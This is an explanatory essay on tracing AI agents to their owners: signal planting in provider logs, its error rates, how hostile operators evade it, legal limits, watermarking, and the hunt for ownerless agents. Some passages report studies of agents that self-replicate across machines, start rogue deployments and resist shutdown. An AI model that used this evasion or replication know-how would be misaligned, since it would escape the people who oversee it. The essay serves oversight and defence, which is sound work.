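Suppose the price service wants to find whoever runs the agent that keeps overwhelming it. It can't ask for a search itself, because only a registered *authority*, such as a police force or an approved company, may do so. The price service reports the problem to the authority, and the trace then has four steps:

1. The authority puts a signal on a page that the agent is about to fetch.
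2. It records the time at which the agent fetches the page.
3. It asks providers to search the sessions that were active at about that time. A session is one run of an agent's calls to its model.
4. A provider that finds the signal warns or suspends its customer, or gives the account details to the authority if the law allows it.

The agent's program sends the page's text to the provider's model, so the signal crosses the observability gap without the agent having to identify itself.

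A *lexical signal* is a string of characters, such as a random code, that the provider finds by searching for an exact match. A *semantic signal* is a feature of meaning or style, such as a web page that reads like a charity's appeal. The provider needs a trained classifier to detect it, but can do so even if the wording changes.

One random string is enough to trace a careless operator's agent, because the operator's program passes on whatever it reads and unrelated sessions almost never contain the same string. A hostile operator might alter incoming text, so the authority would instead use several semantic signals, preferably features the agent needs for its task.

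Any one of these features will also appear in innocent sessions, so the authority picks *k* signals at random from a longer list, and the provider reports a session only if it finds at least *m* of them. Suppose a classifier detects each signal in 90% of the sessions that contain it and wrongly detects it in 10% of those that don't. If the errors are independent, requiring three signals out of five finds 99.1% of marked sessions and wrongly flags 0.86% of the others. Requiring four out of five cuts the false matches to 0.05% but finds only 91.9% of marked sessions. Real errors aren't independent, because a page with one feature of a charity's website probably has others, so the actual rates have to be measured experimentally.

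Text that an agent has read can also serve as a lexical signal if it is unusual enough. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it in July, but it might have known some of the files they had read. If several AI companies had searched their logs for a distinctive passage from one of those files, OpenAI might have found its agents days earlier. It would have needed to search its research systems as well as its customers' accounts.

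### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking. For the conversations, a language model wrote chats and forum threads from 42 scenarios, half harmless (such as customer support) and half malicious (such as scams). The main test of semantic signals used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations.

For web agents, the researchers sampled 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had a model rewrite pages to include the signals. For cyber agents, they built 15 small websites with deliberate security flaws and gave an agent 20 turns to break into each. The agent encountered the signals in the pages it read while looking for a way in.

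Exact-string matching found essentially every marked session, with almost no false matches, when conversations reached the model unchanged. It was less reliable on the web, where many agents tidy up a page before the model sees it. Strings in the visible text still survived the harshest tidying more than 60% of the time.

Semantic signals caused more errors. With five signals and no attempt at evasion, the search recovered about 96–97% of marked sessions in all three settings. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of unmarked sessions it wrongly flagged, was 1.5% for conversations, 10.6% for web pages and 3.6% for cyber agents.

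Some of these errors occur because the signals have to be hard to notice. A hostile operator could spot a very unusual feature, so the researchers chose features that occur fairly often in ordinary material, which means that more innocent sessions match.

### A list of leads

Suppose 100,000 sessions are active in the search window and one of them belongs to the agent. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the search returns about 1,500 false matches, and it also returns the right session 96–97% of the time. A session picked at random from those matches has roughly a 1 in 1,550 chance of being the right one. The search rules out 98.5% of the innocent sessions, but the provider could hardly suspend the 1,500 customers who remain in order to stop the agent.

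Chocron and colleagues intend the provider to rank the matches by score and pass a short list of the best ones to its staff, who would look for other evidence. The result would not trigger enforcement automatically.

Tracing is harder if the authority doesn't know which model the agent uses. If it asked ten providers of this size, they would return about 15,000 false matches in total, and nine of the ten would return only false matches. With a provider-level label, such as the signature on ChatGPT agent's web requests, the authority would at least know which company to ask.

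Stricter settings reduce the false matches but miss more of the sessions that the authority wants:

| Setting | Marked sessions recovered | False-positive rate | False matches in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, five signals | About 96–97% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Web pages, five signals | About 96–97% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web pages, at least five matches required | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
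| Cyber agents, five signals | About 96–97% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Cyber agents, five matches out of seven | 100% | 3.8% | 3,800 |
| The same, with a stricter classifier | 84.4% | 0.7% | 700 |
| The same, with the strictest classifier | 71.9% | 0.1% | 100 |

Even the last setting would leave about 100 unrelated sessions on the list and would miss the right one more than a quarter of the time.

An authority that can reach the agent repeatedly can do better by planting a fresh set of signals each day and looking for accounts that match every time. If each of the 100,000 sessions belonged to a different account that was active every day, and false matches were independent, the 1.5% rate would leave about 23 innocent accounts after two days and probably none after three. The right account would have about a 90% chance of matching on all three days. At the web rate of 10.6%, about 120 innocent accounts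 would remain after three days. These figures are calculations rather than experimental results, and they are probably optimistic, because an account that does the same work every day tends to produce the same false matches.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The cyber test was small. With five signals there were only 28 marked sessions, so one more miss would have lowered the recovery rate by nearly four percentage points. The false-positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions and is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5% to 8%.

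A more serious problem is that the classifier seems to have reacted to extra material on the test pages as well as to the planted signals. Adding the signals had made some very sparse pages longer and richer. The classifier looks for 28 features, and in the cyber test it reported about six in an average unmarked session and nearly 25 in a marked one, although the researchers had never planted more than seven. When it reports 25 features, any five chosen at random will produce more than four matches on average, even if nobody planted them.

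The experiment didn't include unmarked pages of the same length, so its results don't show how much of the success came from the extra text. The cyber results are therefore weak evidence that a provider could pick out a marked page among ordinary, busy websites.

The conversation test was much larger but artificial. The same version of Qwen, an open-weight model, wrote the conversations, inserted the signals and supplied the internal data that the classifier used. Real scammers and their victims write less predictably. Chocron and colleagues want tests that mix different models. No other group appears to have replicated the experiment.

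Search time looks less worrying. The researchers timed exact-string searches on up to 13,000 sessions and found that the time grew in proportion to the number searched. A large provider could also split the work among many machines.

### Operators who resist

Chocron and colleagues also simulated hostile operators who tried to keep the signals out of the provider's logs. A search that requires *m* of *k* signals misses a session that has lost *k* − *m* + 1 of them, so a two-of-three rule fails after two losses and a five-of-seven rule after three. Against the best-informed operator in the semantic tests, the two-of-three rule recovered 64.7% of cyber sessions and the five-of-seven rule recovered 84.4%.

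Recovery was much worse for conversations, falling to 20% when two out of three signals were required. Planting nine signals and still requiring two raised it to 92%, but such a low threshold lets in more false matches. Requiring four out of nine reduced recovery to 47%.

The researchers argue that evasion makes an agent less effective, because an agent that loses the signals also loses information it needs. Their evidence for this is mixed. When an operator tried to defeat exact-string signals, the agent succeeded in 4 of 45 hacking attempts instead of 23. With semantic signals, the best-informed operator's agent did worse in three versions of the test than an agent whose operator didn't try to evade tracing. In the version with five signals, it did slightly better, solving 25% of the challenges instead of 21%. That difference is probably noise, but there were also too few sessions to show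 that evasion reliably hurts performance. A determined attacker might also accept a less effective agent to stay anonymous.

The method is therefore most convincing when the operator isn't hiding, as with the misconfigured price monitor and most of the misaligned agents that researchers have found so far.

### Logs, honesty and a reachable agent

A trace relies on a provider's logs, so it can't find an agent whose operator runs an open-weight model privately. Logs can also be missing when a provider hosts the model. OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs.

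Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible businesses, followed by a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon, so the authority may need to request it from Amazon instead of Anthropic.

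OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without being able to read its customers' content. Its announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI staff would see the type and severity of an alert but not the conversation. In principle, such a system could also look for a planted signal, but the announcement describes no way for an outside authority to request this.

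OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, but it notifies the customer in writing first. A hostile operator would take that notice as a warning, whereas the tracing method assumes that providers keep investigations secret.

Tracing agents through provider logs also depends on providers searching honestly and reporting what they find. That is easier to believe when a customer is responsible than when the provider is. OpenAI was both provider and operator in the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, and it was slow to acknowledge the wiki activity. In such cases, an outside auditor might have to run or check the search.

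Finally, the authority has to get a signal to the agent. This is easy if the agent answers messages or keeps returning to the same website. Otherwise the authority must predict where the agent will go next and plant signals there. Chocron and colleagues tested this approach only indirectly. If a destructive attack lasts an hour and the agent then disappears, investigators can search only for text it has already read.

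### Who gets to request a search

American investigators have already made a similar request. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The government asked OpenAI for the account behind those prompts, and OpenAI complied.

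This was close to a lexical search, except that the suspect supplied the text. Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was highly unlikely, because the warrant covered only an account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses.

A semantic search is more like a *reverse warrant*, in which investigators start with a place or a search term and ask a company for everyone who matches. A warrant for everybody who googled a particular address could find an arsonist, but Pfefferkorn points out that it could also cover party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A semantic search would similarly cover the owners of the 1,500 falsely matched sessions.

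In June 2026, the US Supreme Court considered a reverse warrant from a credit union robbery case. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from a company, and it told a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the records covered only a few hours, whereas an earlier ruling had concerned days or months. Constitutional limits may therefore apply to a search of AI logs even if it covers a short period.

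Courts will probably have to decide that separately. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn (2026) predicted in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it wouldn't settle the question for AI companies. In Pfefferkorn's view, existing US law seems to require a warrant for prompts and responses. Under its *Law enforcement policy* (2025), OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it discloses user data, except in emergencies. A request must also unambiguously identify the account, which an authority tracing an agent can't do.

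The number of requests could grow quickly. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that after Google began complying with reverse warrants for location data, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to resist bulk requests for chatbot data.

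A search can be dangerous even if its results are accurate. A government could put a random string on a page about abortion or a planned protest, and then ask providers whose agents had read it. An exact match would identify the agents' users with hardly any errors. Chocron and colleagues propose authenticating every request and making it auditable, which should deter an impostor or a corrupt official but wouldn't stop a government whose own laws allowed the search.

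Their proposal also allows commercial authorities. A company might have a good reason to trace an agent that is overwhelming its service, but it might also want to know which competitor or journalist was reading its website. Providers would need rules about which harms justify a search and who may request one.

### Marking every user's output

Chocron and colleagues contrast their method with *watermarking*, which hides a detectable pattern in the text a model produces. They argue that a watermark can at best reveal which model wrote a text, not which account it was written for. Two earlier papers suggest otherwise. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines a scheme with a function that traces a text to the user or users whose output it came from. *PersonaMark* (2024) encodes a different user ID in the sentence structure of each customer's text.

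Such a watermark would have some advantages over searching logs. A scam victim could hand over messages already received, so nobody would have to reach the agent again, and the provider would need to keep its customers' watermarking keys but not their conversations. However, tracing a user may take more text than detecting a watermark. A hacking agent that sends short commands might leave too little text to trace, and editing could damage the watermark.

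A personal watermark is also a form of standing identification. It would mark everything each customer's agent wrote, including harmless messages, though only someone with the key could read the mark. In effect, each customer would have a hidden pseudonym that the provider could link to them at any time.

### Tracing on request or identifying everyone

Planting a signal avoids this, because it adds an identifying mark only to what a suspected agent reads. Other agents can still use websites anonymously. The provider can also stop an accident without telling the authority or the victim who the customer is. For the price monitor, the provider would only need to message the retailer and pause its account.

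Tracing agents through provider logs spares people from carrying an identifier, but it reduces their privacy in another way, because providers have to keep the content of their sessions long enough to search it. A standing identifier could work with much less data, since a registry might hold only a code and the name behind it. People who discuss medical or legal problems with an agent might reasonably prefer the identifier.

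*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for China's national agent-identity layer, argues for a standing system that would let investigators reliably trace a harmful action to a definite legal person, but only through due process. On this view, monitoring and preventive controls are useful but don't assign legal responsibility. The paper acknowledges that the person identified may be a front for somebody else. Log searches have the same weakness when an agent uses a stolen API key.

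Standing identifiers are also faster to use in some situations. A website that sees a provider's label can contact the provider immediately, whereas a log search requires a report, a planted signal, a request and a review of the matches. A company that synthesises DNA needs to know who is responsible for an agent before it fills an order, because the order might ship before anybody has a reason to search the logs.

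## Field measurements and the search for ownerless agents

A log search starts with an agent that has already attracted attention. An ownerless agent might do nothing noticeable for months while it earned money or copied itself, so somebody would have to go looking for it. If legitimate agents carried owner bindings, as in the ID system that Hadfield and colleagues propose, searchers could look for agents without them, which would stand out like cars without licence plates.

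The search for ownerless agents depends on nearly all legitimate agents carrying a binding, just as a missing license plate is suspicious only because nearly every car has one. At present, very few legitimate agents carry even a weaker label.

### What agents disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed 30 leading agents using public documents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Only seven published a stable browser label and a list of network addresses that a website could check. Six used labels like those of the ordinary Chrome browser, and Browser Use was marketed as browsing "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet agent didn't identify itself.

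The index records what companies wrote about their agents. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may disclose more than their documentation suggests.

ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its web requests. It uses *Web Bot Auth*, an emerging standard for proving which product sent a request. *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) shows an example of what a website receives. The usual browser label is that of Chrome on a Mac, but separate lines give the address chatgpt.com and a signature. OpenAI makes the signature with a secret key and publishes the matching public key, so any website can check the signature. The signature covers the address of the requested page, so it can't be copied for use on another site, and in Willison's example it expired after an hour.

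Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's provider but does not tie the agent to an owner. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and adds that end users can control the agent. If a user died while an agent was working on a long task, the agent's requests would still carry valid signatures.

Signing is also voluntary. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, list four agents that don't sign: ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. They built a website, turned on free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and sent seven agents to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks.

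Wang and colleagues could recognise all seven agents by how they typed, scrolled and used the mouse. The agents' pointers, for instance, jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Their classifier's score using behaviour alone fell from nearly perfect to between 0.63 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect, on a kind of task missing from its training data. Adding technical details of the browser raised the score to at least 0.93. But the classifier can only match an agent to a product in its training data, and an ownerless copy of Browser Use would look like any other copy.

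### What websites see

The security company Arkose Labs measured live traffic at its customers' logins, registrations, checkouts and similar pages from July to September 2026. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 2.3% of the agent sessions Arkose judged legitimate carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the other 97.7% had no verified disclosure. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions, and no other agent signed at scale.

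Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in this number. It sells a product that sorts agents by behaviour, including what it calls "non-disclosing good agents", and customers need such a product more if few agents identify themselves. It published percentages without the underlying counts and decided for itself which sessions were legitimate. Still, the academic studies point the same way, and a search for missing bindings would fail even if many more agents identified themselves than Arkose reports.

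Arkose also counts only named products as AI agents and classifies all other automation as bots. An ownerless agent running on homemade software would probably be counted as a bot and excluded from the 97.7%.

Some legitimate agents look as if they are hiding. Instinct, a personal agent, keeps changing the technical details that websites use to recognise a device. Arkose rated 96.8% of its sessions as medium or high risk but linked none of them to an attack. The security company Cequence found another consumer agent on a telecom carrier's site, where it posed as a desktop browser while it reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, explains that a browser update exposed it. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to install the new version, while almost all of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours,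 which suggests that one company was updating many machines.

Attackers, by contrast, pose as agents. In one week of October, people trying stolen passwords visited a single online marketplace 414,210 times under the name of a popular consumer agent. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. An unverified name is therefore very little evidence of who is visiting, and anyone measuring adoption has to count signatures instead.

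Cloudflare's data covers far more of the internet but provides less information about agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) that more than half of internet traffic was non-human. Cloudflare's chief executive put the share at 57.4% of requests for web content in June, according to PPC Land. TechnologyChecker used Cloudflare's data for a broader measure in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), and calculated that bots made 35.49% of all web requests between July and September.

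Most of these bots, such as search engcolumns' crawlers and programs that collect text for training AI models, aren't agents in the relevant sense. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises data from the security company HUMAN, describes agent traffic in 2025 as growing very fast but still a tiny percentage of the total. Among Arkose's customers, roughly one protected session in 5,200 came from a named agent. If Arkose's figures all describe the same traffic, a million sessions would include about 190 from named agents, of which about 150 would be legitimate and three or four would carry a signature.

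Weiss and colleagues want bots to identify themselves verifiably, mainly so that publishers can control and charge for access to their content. That commercial pressure might spread signatures faster than safety arguments would. But a publisher can charge OpenAI for access without knowing which of its users asked for the page.

### The base-rate problem

Even if owner bindings became common, ownerless agents might be so rare that most agents without a binding would still be harmless. Suppose that one agent session in 100,000 is ownerless and that 5% of legitimate sessions lack a binding. Among 100,000 sessions, a search for missing bindings would flag the ownerless one and about 5,000 legitimate ones. An investigator who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 800 hours.

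| Legitimate sessions without a binding | False alarms for each ownerless session |
|---|---|
| 97.7%, Arkose's figure for missing signatures | About 97,700 |
| 5% | About 5,000 |
| 0.1% | About 100 |
| 0.001% | About 1 |

If 99.9% of legitimate sessions carried a binding, leaving 0.1% without one, the same investigator could finish in about 17 hours, which might be worthwhile if the agent were dangerous. Currently, 2.3% carry something weaker than a binding.

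The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many ownerless agents exist. If the true rate were one in 10 million, there would be 10,000 false alarms for each ownerless agent, even with 99.9% adoption. The table also assumes that ownerless agents never have bindings. If half of them used stolen bindings, the search would miss that half, and false alarms per agent found would double.

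A website also has to know that a visitor is an agent before it can treat a missing binding as a sign of an ownerless agent, because people don't carry agent bindings either. If half of one million protected sessions came from people, and a detector mistook 0.1% of those sessions for agent sessions, it would report 500 human sessions as ownerless agents. That is more than twice the number of sessions from named agents.

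These are counts of sessions, and one agent may have thousands of them. Grouping sessions by agent would shorten the list, but this would be hard for agents that carry no identifier. Investigators could also narrow the search to places where an ownerless agent would be especially dangerous. A supplier of biological materials can refuse every agent without a binding, without working out which ones are ownerless. Legitimate customers who are turned away then have a reason to obtain a binding.

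### Whether an agent could survive without an owner

This effort would be wasted if ownerless agents couldn't last long. An agent needs a computer to run on, a model to call, and a way to replace either one if it's lost. If a provider hosts the model, the provider can end the agent by closing one account. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its models. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have this weakness.

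In 2024, METR analysed the danger of *rogue replication*, in which agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and multiply without human control. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, and thought that agents could earn money from email scams and obtain computing power without a legal identity. METR was judging what capable agents might do, but the models available at the time couldn't do it.

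The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the component skills of self-replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company, setting the model up on new machines and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, it had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institute scored each skill separately, so a model could do well without completing the whole sequence.

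Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, joined several of these steps together in May 2026. They told agents to break into another machine and install a working copy of an open-weight model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The newest Claude and GPT models did far better than the oldest, although GPT-5.1 was no more successful than GPT-5:

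| Model | Released | Successful copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a version of Qwen instead. Qwen models could copy themselves, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33% of attempts and needed only one data-centre chip. In a separate trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

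The conditions were easy because each target had a simple, deliberate security flaw, no defences and a suitable chip, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target. For a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. A population of agents might survive at that rate if nobody was hunting them, but real defenders would remove copies in the meantime.

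*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) found that failed break-ins may matter less than they seem to. Its experiment released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by itself, into an isolated test network. Individual break-ins often failed, but the worm's copies kept trying until some succeeded, and losing any one machine could not stop them all.

In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) took a more sceptical view. It compared RepliBench with another 2025 study and judged the evidence on autonomous replication to be conflicting. Neither study had shown an agent replicating for a sustained period under realistic conditions, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection. Air and colleagues' experiment fills part of that gap by combining hacking with copying, but it didn't require an agent to earn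 money or survive attempts to remove it.

In early 2026, METR also studied agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, which run without the company's permission, but couldn't have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards agents for appearing to solve a problem by any available means, and extra computing power can help with that. An agent could therefore have a motive to start a rogue deployment without wishing to survive.

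Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the results probably understate what agents can now do. The results make it reasonable to prepare for ownerless agents that spread by themselves, although none of these studies found one on the open internet. A person can already create an ownerless agent much more simply, by setting one up, paying in advance and abandoning it.

### Hidden, dead, bankrupt and inattentive owners

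An agent can seem ownerless even though somebody could still switch it off. For example, a search for missing bindings would have flagged the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, but its operator later came forward.

The search could also make the opposite mistake, because an agent can outlive its owner while its binding remains valid.

| Situation | Owner binding | Who could stop the agent |
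|---|---|---|
| The owner is hiding | Missing or false | The owner, or a host or provider |
| The owner has died | Valid until it expires | The heirs, if they know about it, or a host or provider |
| The owner is bankrupt | Valid until it expires | Whoever takes over the business, or a host or provider |
| The owner isn't paying attention | Valid | The owner, once somebody calls |
| There is no owner | Missing, out of date or stolen | A host or provider, if there is a cooperative one |

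A search for agents with no recorded link to an owner doesn't distinguish hidden owners from absent ones, and it misses agents whose recorded owners are dead, bankrupt or inattentive. These cases need different responses. An inattentive owner needs to be alerted, as OpenAI did when it was unaware of its agents' activity on the German wiki. Finding a hidden owner requires an investigation. If an agent has been abandoned, calling its registered owner may reach nobody.

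Inattentive owners are probably the most common of these. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note that compiled several industry surveys. In these surveys, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared accounts, 31% let agents use a human user's identity, and 68% couldn't reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. Security vendors sponsored the surveys and the methods varied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But an agent on a shared account can easily keep running after the employee who created it leaves the job, while still correctly carrying the company's name.

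Expiry dates would help with all three kinds of overlooked owner. If a person had to renew each binding every 90 days, an agent's binding would stay valid for an average of 45 days after its owner died. The renewal would have to involve something the agent couldn't do itself, since an agent that can book flights can also click a renewal link.

### Following the computers and the money

Websites can observe an agent only when it visits, but the company renting out the computer it runs on has a continuing relationship with whoever pays. That makes the base-rate problem easier to handle. A cloud company might rent AI chips to 20,000 customers, one of which is really an ownerless agent. If 1% of the legitimate customers failed an identity check because their records were out of date, the company would have about 200 false alarms. It could ask every flagged customer to have a named person verify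 their identity within a week. If 95% of the legitimate ones did so, about ten would remain flagged along with the agent.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't hire someone to pose as its owner or pass the check with stolen documents, and that it rents its computer. An agent that has broken into somebody else's machine, as Air and colleagues' did, uses hardware whose legitimate owner would pass any identity check. The host or the owner would have to notice unexplained activity on the machine. Watching only the largest customers wouldn't be enough, because a model that fits on one chip can go unnoticed among the small customers.

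Payment services are another place to look for ownerless agents, because they have information that websites lack. Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that an account's history, mismatched payment details and the speed of spending can reveal that an agent is shopping with a stolen card, though the agent's own behaviour often reveals nothing. The same records might show that an agent was still spending from an account that nobody had logged in to for a year.

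Hadfield and colleagues propose limits on the kinds of transactions agents can make, and procedures for freezing accounts associated with rogue agents. They also warn that excessive restrictions could drive agents towards less regulated systems, such as the cryptocurrencies that the agents on Spore.fun already use. A host could still require a verified customer behind a cryptocurrency payment, so this check matters more when the money is untraceable.

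An unpaid bill is a useful sign that an agent's owner has died or gone bankrupt, and non-payment often gets the agent shut down without further action. An agent on a $2-an-hour server needs about $1,460 a month, and a host that suspends customers who don't pay will eventually switch it off if it has no income. The agents that remain have money left in an account, a source of income or a stolen computer. Investigators can therefore use unpaid bills to find abandoned agents, but are likely to miss the capable ones that METR worried about.

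Expired credentials have a similar bias. An agent that keeps presenting an expired binding is a more specific warning sign than one that never had a binding, because somebody once registered it and has since stopped maintaining the registration. The old record also identifies someone to contact. Many of these cases would be companies that forgot to renew, and a message to the registered owner would resolve most of them. An agent that had escaped deliberately would have little reason to show its old credential, and the companies that issued the credential would have to look for attempts to use it elsewhere.

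## Aggregate reporting as a substitute for tracing individuals

Finding an ownerless agent means picking one out of millions, but governments may also want to know how many agents are running overall, which sectors they work in, how much they do without a person's approval and how often they misbehave. Chan, Ezell and colleagues had many questions of this kind in mind when they argued for showing governments what agents are doing. If governments can answer these questions with statistics, they may not need to know who owns any particular agent.

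### How Clio groups conversations

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises what people use Claude for without anyone reading their conversations. It works in six steps, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024):

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
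2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
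6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something more specific.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is unlikely to stop a provider from producing regular reports.

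Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Step 3 also discards any group that comes from too few accounts, which is a problem with agents because one operator can run thousands of them. If a customer had used a single account to launch the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, Clio would have discarded the whole group.

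### What the statistics can measure

Anthropic has since used the same approach to study agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 *tool calls*, which are individual actions such as running a program or sending an email. Nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 73% of the calls as involving a person in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. It classified 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible.

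The study also found that Claude Code was working for longer without stopping. In early October 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

Statistics can therefore provide some information about sectors and autonomy, at least for one company's customers, but counting the agents is harder. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests from its business customers' software belong to the same agent session, so a thousand tool calls could come from one agent or a thousand. It can link the requests in Claude Code because it built the product, and it has analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. For other software, an accurate count may require attaching a random number to each session, but not binding the session to an owner.

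*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI in June 2026, reports how people used the company's coding agent, Codex. The researchers used automated classifiers instead of reading users' messages. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, and more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated those task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

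These figures would help a government judge how fast agents are spreading, but would be little help in judging how dangerous they are. By 11 June, when the study's data ended, OpenAI's research agents had been posting on the German wiki for more than two weeks. Those agents presumably weren't working for customers, so figures about Codex users wouldn't have revealed them.

Governments can also measure agents without a provider's help. Stein (2026) did so for the UK AI Security Institute, as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. *How are AI agents used?* covers 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing data, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from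 47 to 1,578 in just over a year.

Stein didn't need to know any agent's identity to do this. But a download doesn't prove that anybody used the tool, and the method misses private tools. It also can't show what an agent does with a general-purpose tool such as a web browser.

How often agents misbehave is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because somebody has to decide what counts as misbehavior. In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies using Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the grouped results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

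Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. A question used to produce official statistics on misbehaviour would therefore need a "nothing wrong" option, and an inspector would probably need permission to check some of the original conversations.

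### How much privacy a summary provides

Clio's privacy protections depend on AI models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations to its data. As targets, they invented 100 medical conversations and mixed them with real ones from a public dataset. They then tried to learn each patient's disease from Clio's summaries, knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, their best attack revealed the disease in 39 cases, compared with 22 for guessing from those facts alone.

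A larger dataset gave more protection. In another test, the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when the summary revealed a disease. The attacker answered for 26% of patients when the dataset had 1,000 conversations but for only 2% when it had 100,000, though those answers were still all correct.

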